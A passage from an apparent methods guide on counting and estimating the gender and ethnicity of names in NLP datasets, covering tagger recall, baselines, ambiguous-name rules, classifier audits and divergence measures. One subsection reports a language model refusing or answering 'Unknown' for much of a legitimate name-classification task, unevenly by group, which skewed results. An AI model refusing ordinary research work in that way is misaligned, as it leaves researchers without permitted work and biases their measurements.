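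Dividing by recall corrects the total for a group, but not the count of a single name. If the tagger always labels Charlotte as a city, the name's count is zero and stays zero after the division. For names like Charlotte, May and Will, it is better to find every occurrence by list matching and have a person read a sample.

The other option is to use a better tagger. Xiao and colleagues gave spaCy extra training on clinical text containing names from many groups, and its recall rose from 0.623 to 0.950. When the same kind of training text contained only popular names, recall reached 0.737.

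### Two counts of the same news corpus

Even with a perfect tagger, researchers must decide what to count. The choice matters for CoNLL-2003, also known as CoNLL03, because two teams have counted its names in different units. The dataset consists of about 20,000 sentences from Reuters news articles, with the names marked. Journalists wrote the text, so its names aren't evidence of crowdworkers' habits.

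Mehrabi and colleagues compared the corpus with the births file and counted distinct names. In the training portion they found 1,810 women's names and 2,506 men's, so 58% were men's. They found the same percentage in the training portion of OntoNotes, another collection commonly used to train taggers, which had 2,758 women's names and 3,832 men's.

Scale AI, a company that labels data for machine learning, counted mentions of people's names in CoNLL-2003. Its labellers classified each name as male, female or either by its traditional use. Men's names occurred almost five times as often as women's, so they made up about 83% of the gendered mentions.

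The two figures don't contradict each other, because news articles repeatedly mention the same presidents and footballers. The methods also differ. Matching against the births file can pick up surnames and places, such as Jackson and Jordan, and may count a name given to both boys and girls as both male and female. These errors would pull the result towards an even split, so the choice of unit probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

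A skew in CoNLL-2003 can affect later measurements, because researchers use the corpus to train taggers. Scale AI trained a spaCy tagger on part of it and found that the tagger was 5% more likely to miss an unfamiliar woman's name than an unfamiliar man's. The gap disappeared after the company added sentences with over 400 more women's names. But the Flair model that Xiao and colleagues tested was also trained on CoNLL-2003, and it found 97.4% of names with almost no gender gap. That model builds on a language model already trained on far more text, which may be why the shortage of women in the news articles affected it so little.

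### A fair baseline for distinct names

Mehrabi and colleagues compared the 58% share of men's names with the births file, which lists 67,698 women's names and 41,475 men's. By that standard, women's names should make up 62% of the distinct names, but they make up only 42%.

That standard is too strict, because the 62% depends on the size of the file. Many of the extra women's names are rare, and a small sample will contain few of them. Suppose a population has equal numbers of women and men, and the women share 100 equally common names while the men share 50. Two thirds of the names in the full list are women's. The table shows the average results for random samples with equal numbers of women and men.

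| People in the sample | Distinct women's names | Distinct men's names | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 51% |
| 100 | 39.5 | 31.8 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 99.3 | 50.0 | 67% |

In a sample of 20, almost everyone has a different name, so the split in names is close to the split in people. As the sample grows, men's names start to repeat while new women's names keep appearing. In an unbiased sample of 100 people, 55% of the distinct names would be women's, and anyone who compared the sample with the full list would wrongly conclude that women's names were missing.

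The fair comparison is with random samples of the same size as the dataset:

1. Count the characters or real people in the dataset. Mentions are the wrong number to use here, because repeating a name doesn't involve choosing a new one.
2. Draw that many people at random from the reference table, so that a name with twice as many bearers is twice as likely to come up.
3. Count the distinct women's and men's names in the draw.
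4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The average is the baseline, and the middle 95% of the results show how much to expect from chance alone.

For CoNLL-2003, the baseline would lie between 50% and 62%, since women's names are more varied than men's at any sample size. The observed 42% is below that range, so Mehrabi and colleagues were right that the corpus has too few distinct women's names, but the shortfall may be as small as 8 percentage points rather than 20.

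A second version of the test separates a shortage of women from a lack of variety in their names by drawing as many women and as many men as the dataset contains. In the imaginary population, a sample of 20 women and 80 men would have about 18 distinct women's names and 40 distinct men's names, so women would be 20% of the people but account for 31% of the distinct names.

### Choosing what to count

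Suppose nine stories each name a man called Ben twice, and a tenth names a woman called Rosa 12 times. Rosa accounts for 40% of the mentions, half of the distinct names and one character in ten. All three figures are correct, so which one to use depends on the question.

| Count | To find out | Watch out for |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions | How often each group's names occur in training text | One celebrity or one long text can dominate |
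| Distinct names | How varied each group's names are | The result depends on the size of the dataset |
| Characters | Who the stories are about | Tom and Tommy may be the same boy |
| Documents | How many texts include a group at all | A story with ten men and one woman counts once for each gender |

In crowdsourced fiction, characters are usually the best unit to count. For very short stories, a researcher can count each distinct name in a story as one character. This is wrong only when two characters share a name or one character has two names. Longer fiction requires software to work out which names and pronouns refer to the same person, and that software makes errors.

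News and benchmarks mention many real people, and it helps to count them separately from invented characters. Workers choose the names of characters they invent, but when they write a question about a president, they choose only the person and the name comes with that choice. Entity linking is useful for separating the two groups, even if a tagger does the rest of the counting.

In a benchmark, each test item is a document, and counting the items that mention a group shows how much of the score depends on them. The baseline must also be calculated per document. If half the population are women, a story with two randomly chosen characters has a 75% chance of including at least one woman. A dataset in which only half of such stories name a woman therefore names women less often than expected.

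## Estimating gender and ethnicity from counted names

After correcting the counts, researchers use a reference table to estimate gender or ethnicity from them. This is easy for names that only one group uses, but many names belong to several groups. The rule for dividing a shared name's count among those groups can change the estimates far more than a tagger's errors do.

### Three rules for ambiguous names

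For each name, let *m* be the number of mentions and *p* the share of the name's bearers who are women. The three usual rules are:

- Majority label. Every mention goes to the name's largest group. Women's share = (Σ *m* for names with *p* above 50%) ÷ (Σ *m* for all names).
- Threshold. The researcher keeps only names with at least, say, 90% of their bearers in one group. Women's share = (Σ *m* for names with *p* of 90% or more) ÷ (Σ *m* for names with *p* of 90% or more, or 10% or less).
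- Fractional assignment. Each mention is split in proportion to the name's bearers. Women's share = (Σ *m* × *p*) ÷ (Σ *m*).

Here are all three rules applied to a dataset with three names and invented figures.

| Name | Mentions | Women among bearers | Women's mentions: majority | 90% threshold | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsay | 100 | 95% | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Jordan | 200 | 40% | 0 | dropped | 80 |
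| Cameron | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 400 | | 100 of 400 | 100 of 200 | 185 of 400 |
| Women's share | | | 25% | 50% | 46% |

If 40% of the Jordans in the dataset really are women, the majority label counts 80 mentions of women as mentions of men. The threshold drops every Jordan, which removes half the data. Collecting more text would not fix either problem. Gautam and colleagues describe the first as systematic error and the second as selection bias.

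With more than two groups, the largest group may not be a majority. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022) gives the 2010 Census figures for the surname Lee: 43.8% Asian, 37.3% white and 16.9% Black. Labeling each surname by its largest group would count every Lee as Asian.

Kozlowski's team also tried several methods with a 90% threshold on 1.6 million US-based scientific authors, and all the methods undercounted Black authors. Black and white Americans share many names, partly because slaveholders named the people they enslaved, so not many names are at least 90% Black. However, the undercount was measured against a fractional count, which is also an estimate, so the test shows that thresholding and fractional counting disagree but not which is right.

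*Who Gets Counted?* checks an estimate against people's own answers, using voters in North Carolina, who report their race when they register. The researchers sampled 19,998 voters, a quarter of them Black, and estimated the Black share without using those answers.

| Information used | Majority label | Fractional assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Surname and county | 21.9% | 22.0% |
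| First name and surname (pyethnicity) | 22.2% | 24.7% |

The true figure was 25%. Fractional assignment helped most when the information was weakest, and made almost no difference once the county was included.

### What fractional assignment assumes

Fractional assignment assumes that a dataset uses each name for women and men in the same proportions as the reference population does. A skewed dataset probably breaks this assumption. If writers mostly write about men, more of the people named Jordan in their text will be men than in the population, so the estimate will be too close to the population's gender balance and understate the skew.

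*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) reports that women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. A table based on all members' names would probably underestimate the share of women in the first section and overestimate it in the second. The same effect probably explains much of the 15.1% in the voter test, since the surname table describes a country that is about 12% Black.

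A researcher can assume instead that women in the dataset have each name as often as women in the population do, however many women there are. If the reference population is half women, each name's share becomes

*p*′ = (*p* × *s*) ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*))

where *s* is the current estimate of women's share of the dataset. In the example with three names, starting from 46% lowers Jordan's share from 40% to 36% and the overall estimate to 44%. Repeating the calculation with each new estimate brings the result down to 41%, where it settles.

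For gender, pronouns in the text can help decide between the two assumptions:

1. For each common ambiguous name, find the characters the text calls "he" or "she".
2. Calculate the share who are "she".
3. If this differs clearly from the table's share, use the dataset's own figure for that name.

Suppose pronouns show the gender of 80 Jordans, and only 20 are "she". Replacing the 40% estimate of Jordans who are women with 25% gives 155 women's mentions out of 400, or 39%. The check is imperfect because a pronoun may refer to someone else in the story, and many characters have no pronoun. But even a few hundred characters are enough to show that workers use Jordan mainly for boys. Ethnicity can't be checked this way because short stories rarely mention it.

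### Comparing how groups are described

Fractional assignment is less reliable for comparing how the texts in a dataset portray two groups than for estimating the groups' shares. If the texts describe women as pretty and men as strong, counting every Jordan as 40% female mixes descriptions of men into the women's average, which makes the difference look smaller than it is.

Majority labels can also exaggerate the gap between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bank that approves every loan in a rich neighbourhood and none in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. Labelling everyone by their neighbourhood's majority group raises the estimated gap to 100 points.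 Fractional assignment gives the correct 40 points, but only because approval in this example depends on the neighbourhood and not on the group.

When the outcome does depend on the group, both rules can greatly understate the difference between groups. In the North Carolina sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats. *Who Gets Counted?* reports that majority labels understated this gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool, and fractional assignment understated it by 58% to 81%. A method called BIRDiE, which estimates race and party together, came within three percentage points of the actual gap. Studies of stereotypes in a dataset should therefore use pronouns instead of names where possible, or restrict the comparison to names with little ambiguity.

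### Names missing from the tables

No table covers every name. Kozlowski's team found no match for the first author's surname in 18.75% of the articles they studied. They recommend giving unmatched people the average breakdown of the matched people in the same dataset. The national breakdown would have been badly wrong for their dataset, where 24.5% of matched authors were Asian, compared with 5% of the country. But the recommended method produces the same overall shares as dropping the unmatched names, so it still undercounts any group whose names are often missing from the table.

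A classifier, which estimates a group from the spelling of a name, can do better. *Equal accuracy for Andrew and Abubakar* (Hafner, Peifer and Hafner, 2023) describes a method that cuts names into overlapping three-letter pieces, so that Hafner becomes Haf, afn, fne and ner. The program learns how common each piece is in each group from names whose group is known, then combines the evidence from the pieces of a new name. Newer classifiers use neural networks that process the letters in order.

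Many classifiers return probabilities, which can replace *p* in the fractional formula. These probabilities depend on the mix of people in the training data. Hafner and colleagues trained their classifier, N2E, on equal numbers of names from each group, so its raw probabilities reflect groups of equal size. They would need reweighting to estimate shares of a real population.

Surnames and places can be combined using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG):

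P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

The symbol ∝ means that the results for all groups still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose 30% of people with a surname are Black and 70% are white, and a town is home to 6 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 10,000 white Americans. The products are 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Dividing by their sum gives a resident with that surname a 1.8 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 56% chance of being Black.

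This calculation assumes that, within each group, people with different surnames are spread across the country in the same way. According to Chen and colleagues, a US regulator used BISG in a case that ended in a $98 million fine for a car-loan company. In the North Carolina test, using surnames alone correctly identified 16.7% of Black voters. Adding the county raised this to 54.7%, and adding the much smaller census tract raised it to 62.8%.

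Fictional characters seldom have an address, but if a character has a first name and a surname, the first name can replace the town in the formula.

### Who gets misclassified

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Lockhart, King and Munsch emailed about 140,000 authors of articles in sociology, economics and communication, and 19,924 answered questions about their own identity. The researchers then ran the authors' published names through four tools that infer gender and four that infer race.

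Genderize.io, the most popular tool for inferring gender from names, was wrong for 4.6% of authors overall. It misclassified women 3.5 times as often as men, so a count based on its labels would overcount men. Its error rate was 13% for Chinese men and 43% for Chinese women. Raising the confidence threshold to 99% did not remove the differences between groups.

Writing Chinese names in the Latin alphabet causes part of the problem. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) gives two names, one masculine and one feminine, that both become Zhang Wei, so no classifier can tell them apart from those letters. It also found, in a check on 4.5 million scientists, that gender tools do much worse on East Asian names in Latin letters than on Western names.

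For race, the best tool in the survey was predictrace, with an overall error rate of 14%. It misclassified fewer than 10% of white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese authors, but between 55% and 80% of those who were Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern or North African. The scoring was lenient, because a match with any one of the races an author had chosen counted as correct.

Hafner and colleagues audited three classifiers trained on different sources: EthnicityEstimator on the UK census, NamePrism on emails and Twitter, and a version of ethnicolr on Wikipedia. They tested them on company directors and other officers from the UK's business register, with equal numbers in each group.

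| Classifier | Anglo-American or British names identified | African names identified |
|---|---|---|
| EthnicityEstimator | 68% | 37% |
| NamePrism | 80% | 38% |
| ethnicolr (Wikipedia version) | 64% | 33% |

EthnicityEstimator identified 95% of Chinese names, while the Wikipedia version of ethnicolr identified only 18% of Germanic ones, so accuracy didn't simply depend on whether a country was rich or poor. The same version of ethnicolr identified 70% of British men and 48% of British women, possibly in part because many women take a husband's surname.

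For measuring skew, false matches matter as much as missed names. Only 33% of the people NamePrism labelled Anglo-American belonged to that group, compared with 83% of those it labelled African. Combined with the share of each group that it identified correctly, these figures imply that NamePrism counted about 2.4 times as many Anglo-Americans as there were, and fewer than half as many Africans. A dataset with equal numbers of both would appear to have five times as many Anglo-Americans as Africans.

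The audit's one serious weakness is that the business register records nationality, not ethnicity. The test counts a white South African as African, so a classifier that labels her European is marked wrong even though it may be correct. The error rates for ethnicity itself could be noticeably lower for some groups.

### Language models that decline to answer

Language models can also classify names, but some of them leave many names unlabelled. *Who Gets Counted?* compared three models with seven conventional tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct for 89.3% of the white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters it labelled, the highest figure of any tool, but it labelled only about half of the voters in these groups. It refused to answer for about a fifth and answered "Unknown" for more than a quarter.

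Haiku's high accuracy was largely the result of skipping difficult names. On the voters that Haiku labelled, pyethnicity was correct 90.0% of the time. A confidence threshold also skips difficult names, and when pyethnicity labelled only the half of the sample it was most confident about, it was correct 94.1% of the time.

| Voters' own answer | Left unlabelled by Haiku |
|---|---|
| White | 67.5% |
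| Black | 75.0% |
| Hispanic | 18.2% |
| Asian | 29.4% |

Because the missing labels were so unevenly distributed, Haiku labelled as Black only 9.7% of the voters it gave a label, compared with a true share of 25%. The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B, labelled more than 90% of the voters but were less accurate on those they labelled.

The wording of the request also mattered. In a test on 200 voters, asking about "ethnic or cultural background" instead of race made Haiku leave 99% of the names unlabelled. All three models are at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. Anyone using a language model for this purpose should report how many names in each group it leaves unlabelled, not just its accuracy on the rest.

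### People the categories leave out

Name tables and the usual tools divide everyone into women and men, so every estimate of women's share implies that the rest are men, and non-binary people can't appear in the result. In the survey of social scientists, all four gender tools were wrong about all 139 non-binary authors. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer scientists, had the same problem with its four gender tools. A better table of names would not help, because US birth statistics have no non-binary category. The pronoun "they" may identify some non-binary characters, but it can also refer to several people or to someone whose gender the writer left open.

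Name-based estimates also often miss multiracial people. The North Carolina sample included 2,000 voters who were multiracial, American Indian or of some "Other" race, and no tool tested could return any of those categories. The surname-only version of wru labelled 67% of these voters white. Kozlowski and colleagues removed the American Indian and multiracial groups from their analysis because names gave too little information about them. Fractional assignment can estimate a multiracial share if the name table has a column for it, but few names are distinctive enough to make the estimate reliable for a small group.

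The racial categories come from the US government and have changed over time. The first US census, in 1790, separated free white people, other free people and slaves. The modern census treats Hispanic origin as separate from race, but name tables usually combine the two into one list. Between the 2000 and 2010 censuses, 6.1% of Americans changed their answer about race or ethnicity.

These categories fit people outside the United States less well. In the survey of social scientists, many of whom work in other countries, 5.9% wrote their own description instead of choosing a listed race, and 2.9% skipped the question.

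### Can names stand for identity?

Gautam and colleagues object to inferring gender or ethnicity from names at all. Parents usually choose a person's name, and it may match neither how the person identifies nor how others see them. Researchers can't know the error rate without asking the people concerned, and a rate measured on one population may not apply to another. The errors also mostly affect people whom datasets already represent poorly. Gautam and colleagues conclude that it is unacceptable to present results about real people based only on their names.

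The paper somewhat overstates the error rates. It cites the survey of social scientists for overall error rates of up to 86%, but 86% was the accuracy of the best race tool. The overall error rates for race ran from 14% to 53%. This correction barely weakens the argument, which rests mainly on the differences between groups.

The usual defense of name-based estimates is that they can be useful for large groups even when many individual labels are wrong. Lockhart, King and Munsch accept aggregate estimates if researchers check them against self-reports from the same population. EthnicityEstimator requires at least 100 names and returns only the overall breakdown.

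Aggregation removes errors only if they cancel out. In the voter test, estimates of the Black share from names alone ranged from 5.5% to 24.7%, depending on the tool and the rule, and a larger sample would not have brought the lowest estimate closer to 25%. The argument for relying on aggregates is therefore convincing only when someone has checked the method on similar people.

The objection has less force for invented characters, who have no identity apart from the text. Gautam and colleagues call research on imaginary people "marginally acceptable", because it may still reinforce the idea that names reveal gender. They also repeat Weitman's 1981 advice that "inferences from names must be to the givers of these names". In a crowdsourced story, the giver is the worker who wrote it, so counting names is a fair way to study which names workers choose. Pronouns can often confirm the gender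 the worker had in mind. For ethnicity, a count usually supports only a statement about names, such as "4% of the characters have names borne mostly by Black Americans".

Real people named in news articles and benchmarks need more care. If they have publicly described their own gender or ethnicity, researchers should use that description instead of inferring it from the name. Publishing a label for each person can also cause harm that publishing an overall percentage does not. Gautam and colleagues point to published lists that put a gender beside each NLP author's name. These misgender some researchers and use names that others have abandoned, and later studies have continued to rely on the lists.

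## Calculating how far a dataset departs from the population

After estimating how many mentions belong to each group, researchers can measure the gap between the dataset and the population in several ways. A gap that looks serious on one measure can count as "excellent" on another.

A hypothetical dataset of 250 short stories contains 1,000 mentions of people's names, after correction for those the tagger missed. Of these, 400 are women's names and 600 are men's. The reference population is 51% women and 49% men.

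### Three measures of the gap

The representation ratio is a group's share of the dataset divided by its share of the population:

women: 0.40 ÷ 0.51 = 0.78

men: 0.60 ÷ 0.49 = 1.22

Women's names are 22% rarer than they would be in a dataset that matched the population, and men's are 22% more common. The ratio shows which groups are underrepresented, but not by how many mentions. A ratio of 0.78 means 110 missing mentions for women, but only about two for a group that makes up 1% of the population.

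Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences in share, ignoring their signs:

distance = ½ × (|0.40 − 0.51| + |0.60 − 0.49|) = 0.11

To match the population, 110 of the 1,000 mentions would have to change from men's names to women's. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) uses this distance to judge surveys, partly because it is easy to interpret.

Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the representation ratio over all the mentions:

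divergence = 0.40 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.51) + 0.60 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.49) = 0.024 nats

Nats are the unit for natural logarithms; with base 2, the same divergence is 0.035 bits. The divergence gives large gaps more weight than the distance does. If women's share fell to 29%, the distance would double to 0.22, but the divergence would quadruple to 0.10 nats. The divergence also depends on the order of comparison, although here swapping the dataset and the population only changes it from 0.024 to 0.025 nats.

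| Dataset | Representation ratios | Total variation distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% women, 60% men | 0.78 and 1.22 | 0.11 | 0.024 |
| 62% women, 38% men | 1.22 and 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.024 |
| Matches the population, except that a group making up 1% of it is missing | 0 for that group, 1.01 for the rest | 0.01 | 0.010 |

The distance and the divergence are the same whether women's or men's names are underrepresented, and both change little when a small group is missing entirely. Only the ratios show which group is underrepresented or missing, so a single overall number is not enough.

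Unlike the ratios, the distance gives an upper limit on how far a skewed mix of groups can distort an average, as *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* explains. Suppose that half of the mentions of men and 30% of the mentions of women occur in stories about sport. The overall figure is then 42%, compared with 39.8% if the dataset had the population's mix of men and women. The difference could reach 11 percentage points only if every mention of a man and no mention of a woman came from a sport story. The limit covers only distortion from the mix, so the error can be larger if the stories also describe women in an unrealistic way.

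Some researchers translate these measures into verbal grades, and the grades conflict:

- Hadfield and Konya call a distance below 0.2 "excellent", so the example passes easily.
- An aviation-safety scale in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) gives the same grade to a divergence below 0.05, so the example passes again.
- *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery*, a review of eye-surgery trials, uses the representation ratio under another name. It treats anything below 0.8 or above 1.2 as a misrepresentation, so the example fails for both women and men.

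The clinical cut-offs suit gender better than the other two sets do. Hadfield and Konya designed their scale for surveys with up to thousands of categories, where a close match is hard to achieve. With two groups, a dataset with 32% women's names would still be rated "excellent", and one with no women's names would have a distance of only 0.51. Reporting the numbers without a grade is better.

### Names missing from the reference table

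Kullback–Leibler divergence often fails when researchers compare individual names instead of groups. The formula divides by each name's share of the population, which is zero if the name isn't in the reference table. A single mention of a character called Zorvath would make the divergence infinite, even if the other 999 mentions in the dataset matched the population perfectly.

Swapping the dataset and the population doesn't help. *Adversarial Selection* (2026) points out that the divergence is then undefined whenever the sample lacks something the population contains. A dataset with 1,000 mentions can't include all 53,615 first names in the 2020 Census table.

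A common fix is to give missing names a tiny share of the population instead of zero, but the result then depends on the share chosen. If 100 of a dataset's 1,000 mentions each had a different name missing from the table, assuming a share of one in a million for each name would add 0.69 nats to the divergence, while assuming one in a billion would add 1.38.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of AI-generated faces, also reports total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which both stay between 0 and 1. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the dataset and the population with the average of the two, so it never divides by zero.

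These measures have a different problem with individual names, because even a random sample is far from the population when there are many names. If a population had 10,000 equally common names, 1,000 random mentions would include only about 950 of them, and the distance would be about 0.90. A name-by-name distance therefore means little without the distances of random samples of the same size for comparison.

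### Testing the gap against chance

The 11-point gap needs no significance test if it is only meant to describe these 250 stories. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) omits such tests because it compares two fixed distributions. A test is useful when the stories represent a larger set, such as everything the same kind of workers might have written under the same instructions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark questions this way, as a random draw from a larger, unseen collection.

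The simplest test starts with the standard error, which measures how much women's share would typically vary from one random sample to another:

standard error = √(0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 1,000) = 0.016

Dividing the gap by the standard error gives *z* = 0.11 ÷ 0.016, or about 7. Chance alone produces a *z* above 2 about 5% of the time and a *z* of 7 almost never.

This calculation assumes that each mention is a separate random choice, which is false for stories. Mostafazadeh and colleagues showed their workers a sample story about Bill and Sam that has six mentions, but its writer chose only two names.

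News articles repeat names too. Church's *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* split each Associated Press article from 1990 in half. Noriega, the Panamanian ruler, appeared by name in the second half of 0.79% of all articles, but in 71% of those that named him in the first half. For John, the figures were 6.8% and 18%. First names repeat less in news because later mentions usually give the surname. Characters in short stories often have only a first name, so their names probably repeat more like Noriega's than John's.

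Ignoring this repetition makes chance differences look real. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) repeatedly split 1,844 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates into two random groups, so any difference in their vocabulary was due to chance. A standard test should have flagged about 5% of the words as significantly different, but in most of the splits it flagged many more.

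If every story has the same number of mentions, the correction is

corrected standard error = simple standard error × √(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of mentions per story and *r* is the correlation between mentions in the same story. When *r* is 1, every story names only women or only men. When it is 0, the gender of one name says nothing about the others. With four mentions per story and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.016 × √3.7 = 0.030, and *z* falls to about 3.6. The gap is still very unlikely to be chance, but the 1,000 mentions provide only as much evidence as 270 independent ones.

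Real stories vary in length, and Miller gives a general formula that uses the actual groups in the data. Applying it to two reading-comprehension benchmarks, where several questions share a passage, raised the standard error by 10% in one and tripled it in the other, which is too much variation for a safe rule of thumb.

### Resampling by story or by worker

Resampling whole stories, a method called the bootstrap, is another way to allow for repetition. It works for any of the measures and doesn't require an estimate of the correlation.

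1. Draw 250 stories at random from the 250 in the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it. Some stories will come up twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Calculate women's share of the mentions in the stories drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the results as the range of uncertainty.

For the example, this would give a range of roughly 34% to 46% for women's share. The population's 51% is well outside it.

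Resampling stories still treats each story as independent, although a worker who likes writing about men may do so repeatedly. Researchers can instead resample workers and include all the stories by each worker drawn. If 50 workers wrote five stories each, and mentions in different stories by the same worker have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error rises to 0.036 and *z* falls to about 3.0.

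Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the choice should depend on how the data were sampled. Resampling by story is appropriate for asking what the same workers would write next, and resampling by worker for asking what different workers would have written. Researchers studying crowdsourced datasets usually want to know about crowdworkers in general, so resampling by worker should be the default. This requires the dataset to identify which stories each worker wrote, even if only by an anonymous number.

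The number of workers then determines how reliable the test is, so a dataset with 100,000 mentions by 30 workers is a small sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual standard errors, including those corrected for grouping, are unreliable in small samples.

Very large datasets have the opposite problem, because even trivial gaps become statistically significant. In a dataset with a million independent mentions, a women's share of 50.8% would be four standard errors below 51%. Significance means only that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so readers also need to know its size. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) reports that all the provinces in a set of invented Korean personas differed significantly from official figures, but by an average of only 0.06 percentage points.

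### Measuring repetition separately

None of the measures of group share would change if all 600 men's mentions in the example were Tom. Repetition needs its own measure, such as the effective number of names:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of all names)

Four equally common names have shares of 0.25 each. The squares of the shares add up to 0.25, and the effective number is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.52 and the effective number is 1.9, so those four names provide about as much variety as two equally common ones.

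Suppose the 400 mentions of women in the example are spread evenly over 40 names, with 10 mentions each. The mentions of men include 240 of Tom and 10 of each of 36 other names.

| | Mentions | Distinct names | Effective number of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Men's names | 600 | 37 | 5.9 |

Women are underrepresented, but their names are much more varied than men's. Adding women's names would improve the gender balance but would not change the number of times the name Tom appears.

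The sum of squared shares is also the chance that two randomly drawn mentions have the same name, if the first is put back before the second draw. In small samples this overstates repetition, because it includes the chance of drawing the same mention twice. Mozo Quesada and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the chance for two different characters:

chance of a shared name = sum of *c* × (*c* − 1) ÷ (*N* × (*N* − 1))

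Here *c* is the number of characters with a given name, and *N* is the number of all named characters. If ten characters all have different names, the uncorrected formula gives a 10% chance, but the corrected one gives zero.

The result depends on what counts as the same name. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested methods for varying the names in model-written stories. With one method, the chance of a shared name was 0.36% when they compared full names and 1.0% when they compared only first names, which made Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne a match.

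The effective number can also describe how evenly crowdworkers shared the work. In ROCStories, one of the 932 workers wrote about 6% of the stories. Even if the others had written the same number each, the effective number of workers would be about 208.

### Rare names

A rare name's absence from a dataset usually proves little. If 1 person in 5,000 has a name, the chance that 1,000 random mentions don't include it is

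(1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 = 82%

Repetition within stories makes absence even less informative. If each of the 250 stories used one name four times, the name in question would have only 250 chances to appear and would be absent 95% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 15,000 independent mentions.

The representation ratio is useless for a name with 0.2 expected mentions. The ratio is 0 if the name doesn't appear and 5 if it appears once, so it can't be close to 1 even when the dataset is a perfect random sample.

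Hadfield and Konya expect a sample to contain every category whose population share is above 1 divided by the sample size. For a sample of 1,000 mentions, these are the names shared by more than 1 in 1,000 people. This rule is a little generous, because a name at the cut-off would be missing from 37% of random samples.

One remedy is to group rare names. The chi-square test, a standard way to compare observed counts with expected ones, is unreliable when an expected count is below about 5, according to *Finding Structure in Text, Genome and Other Symbolic Sequences* (2012). If each name has 0.2 expected mentions, a group needs 25 names to reach 5. A larger group gives a clearer answer. If 500 such names together cover 10% of the population, a matching dataset should mention them about 100 times. Finding 40 mentions would give a ratio of 0.40 and a *z* of about 6, which falls to 3.3 after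 the correction for repetition within stories.

Researchers should choose the groups before looking at the dataset's counts, for example by grouping all names below a certain share in the reference table. Otherwise, they could put all the absent names in one group and find a shortage in any dataset.

The other remedy is a smoothed log ratio, which keeps a result for each name but reduces the extreme ones:

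smoothed log ratio = log₂((observed + *k*) ÷ (expected + *k*))

The constant *k* is often 1. A result of 1 means the name is roughly twice as common as expected, and −1 means it is roughly half as common.

| Expected mentions | Observed mentions | Without smoothing | With *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | minus infinity | −0.26 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.32 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 5 | −2.00 | −1.81 |

Without smoothing, the absent rare name appears to have the worst shortage in the dataset. Smoothing brings its measured shortage close to zero, so the common name with 5 mentions instead of 20 stands out.

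Mildenberger's version of the formula compares two collections of text and adds *k* to the raw counts in both. This distorts the result when a population table replaces the second collection. If 66,000 of 331 million people have a name, adding 1 to that count has almost no effect, but adding 1 to zero mentions in the dataset makes the name look five times as common as it should be. The formula above prevents this by converting the population count to an expected number of mentions.

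Testing many names separately is also likely to produce false alarms. Among 1,000 names with no real gap, about 50 would pass the usual 5% threshold. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.005%. Mildenberger recommends using significance to decide which results to keep, then ranking those by the size of the difference.

### Gender and ethnicity together

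A dataset can match the population on gender and on ethnicity but still leave out most of the people in one combination of the two. Suppose the makers of the example dataset replace 110 men's names with women's, so women now have 510 mentions and men 490. Suppose also that 20% of the population is Black, and that names mostly associated with Black people now make up 20% of the mentions.

| Group | Expected mentions | Mentions in the dataset | Representation ratio |
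|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 102 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Black men | 98 | 180 | 1.84 |
| Other women | 408 | 490 | 1.20 |
| Other men | 392 | 310 | 0.79 |
| All women | 510 | 510 | 1.00 |
| All Black people | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |

The total variation distance is zero for gender and ethnicity taken separately, but 0.16 for their four combinations. Four fifths of the expected mentions of Black women are missing, which cannot be seen from the separate totals.

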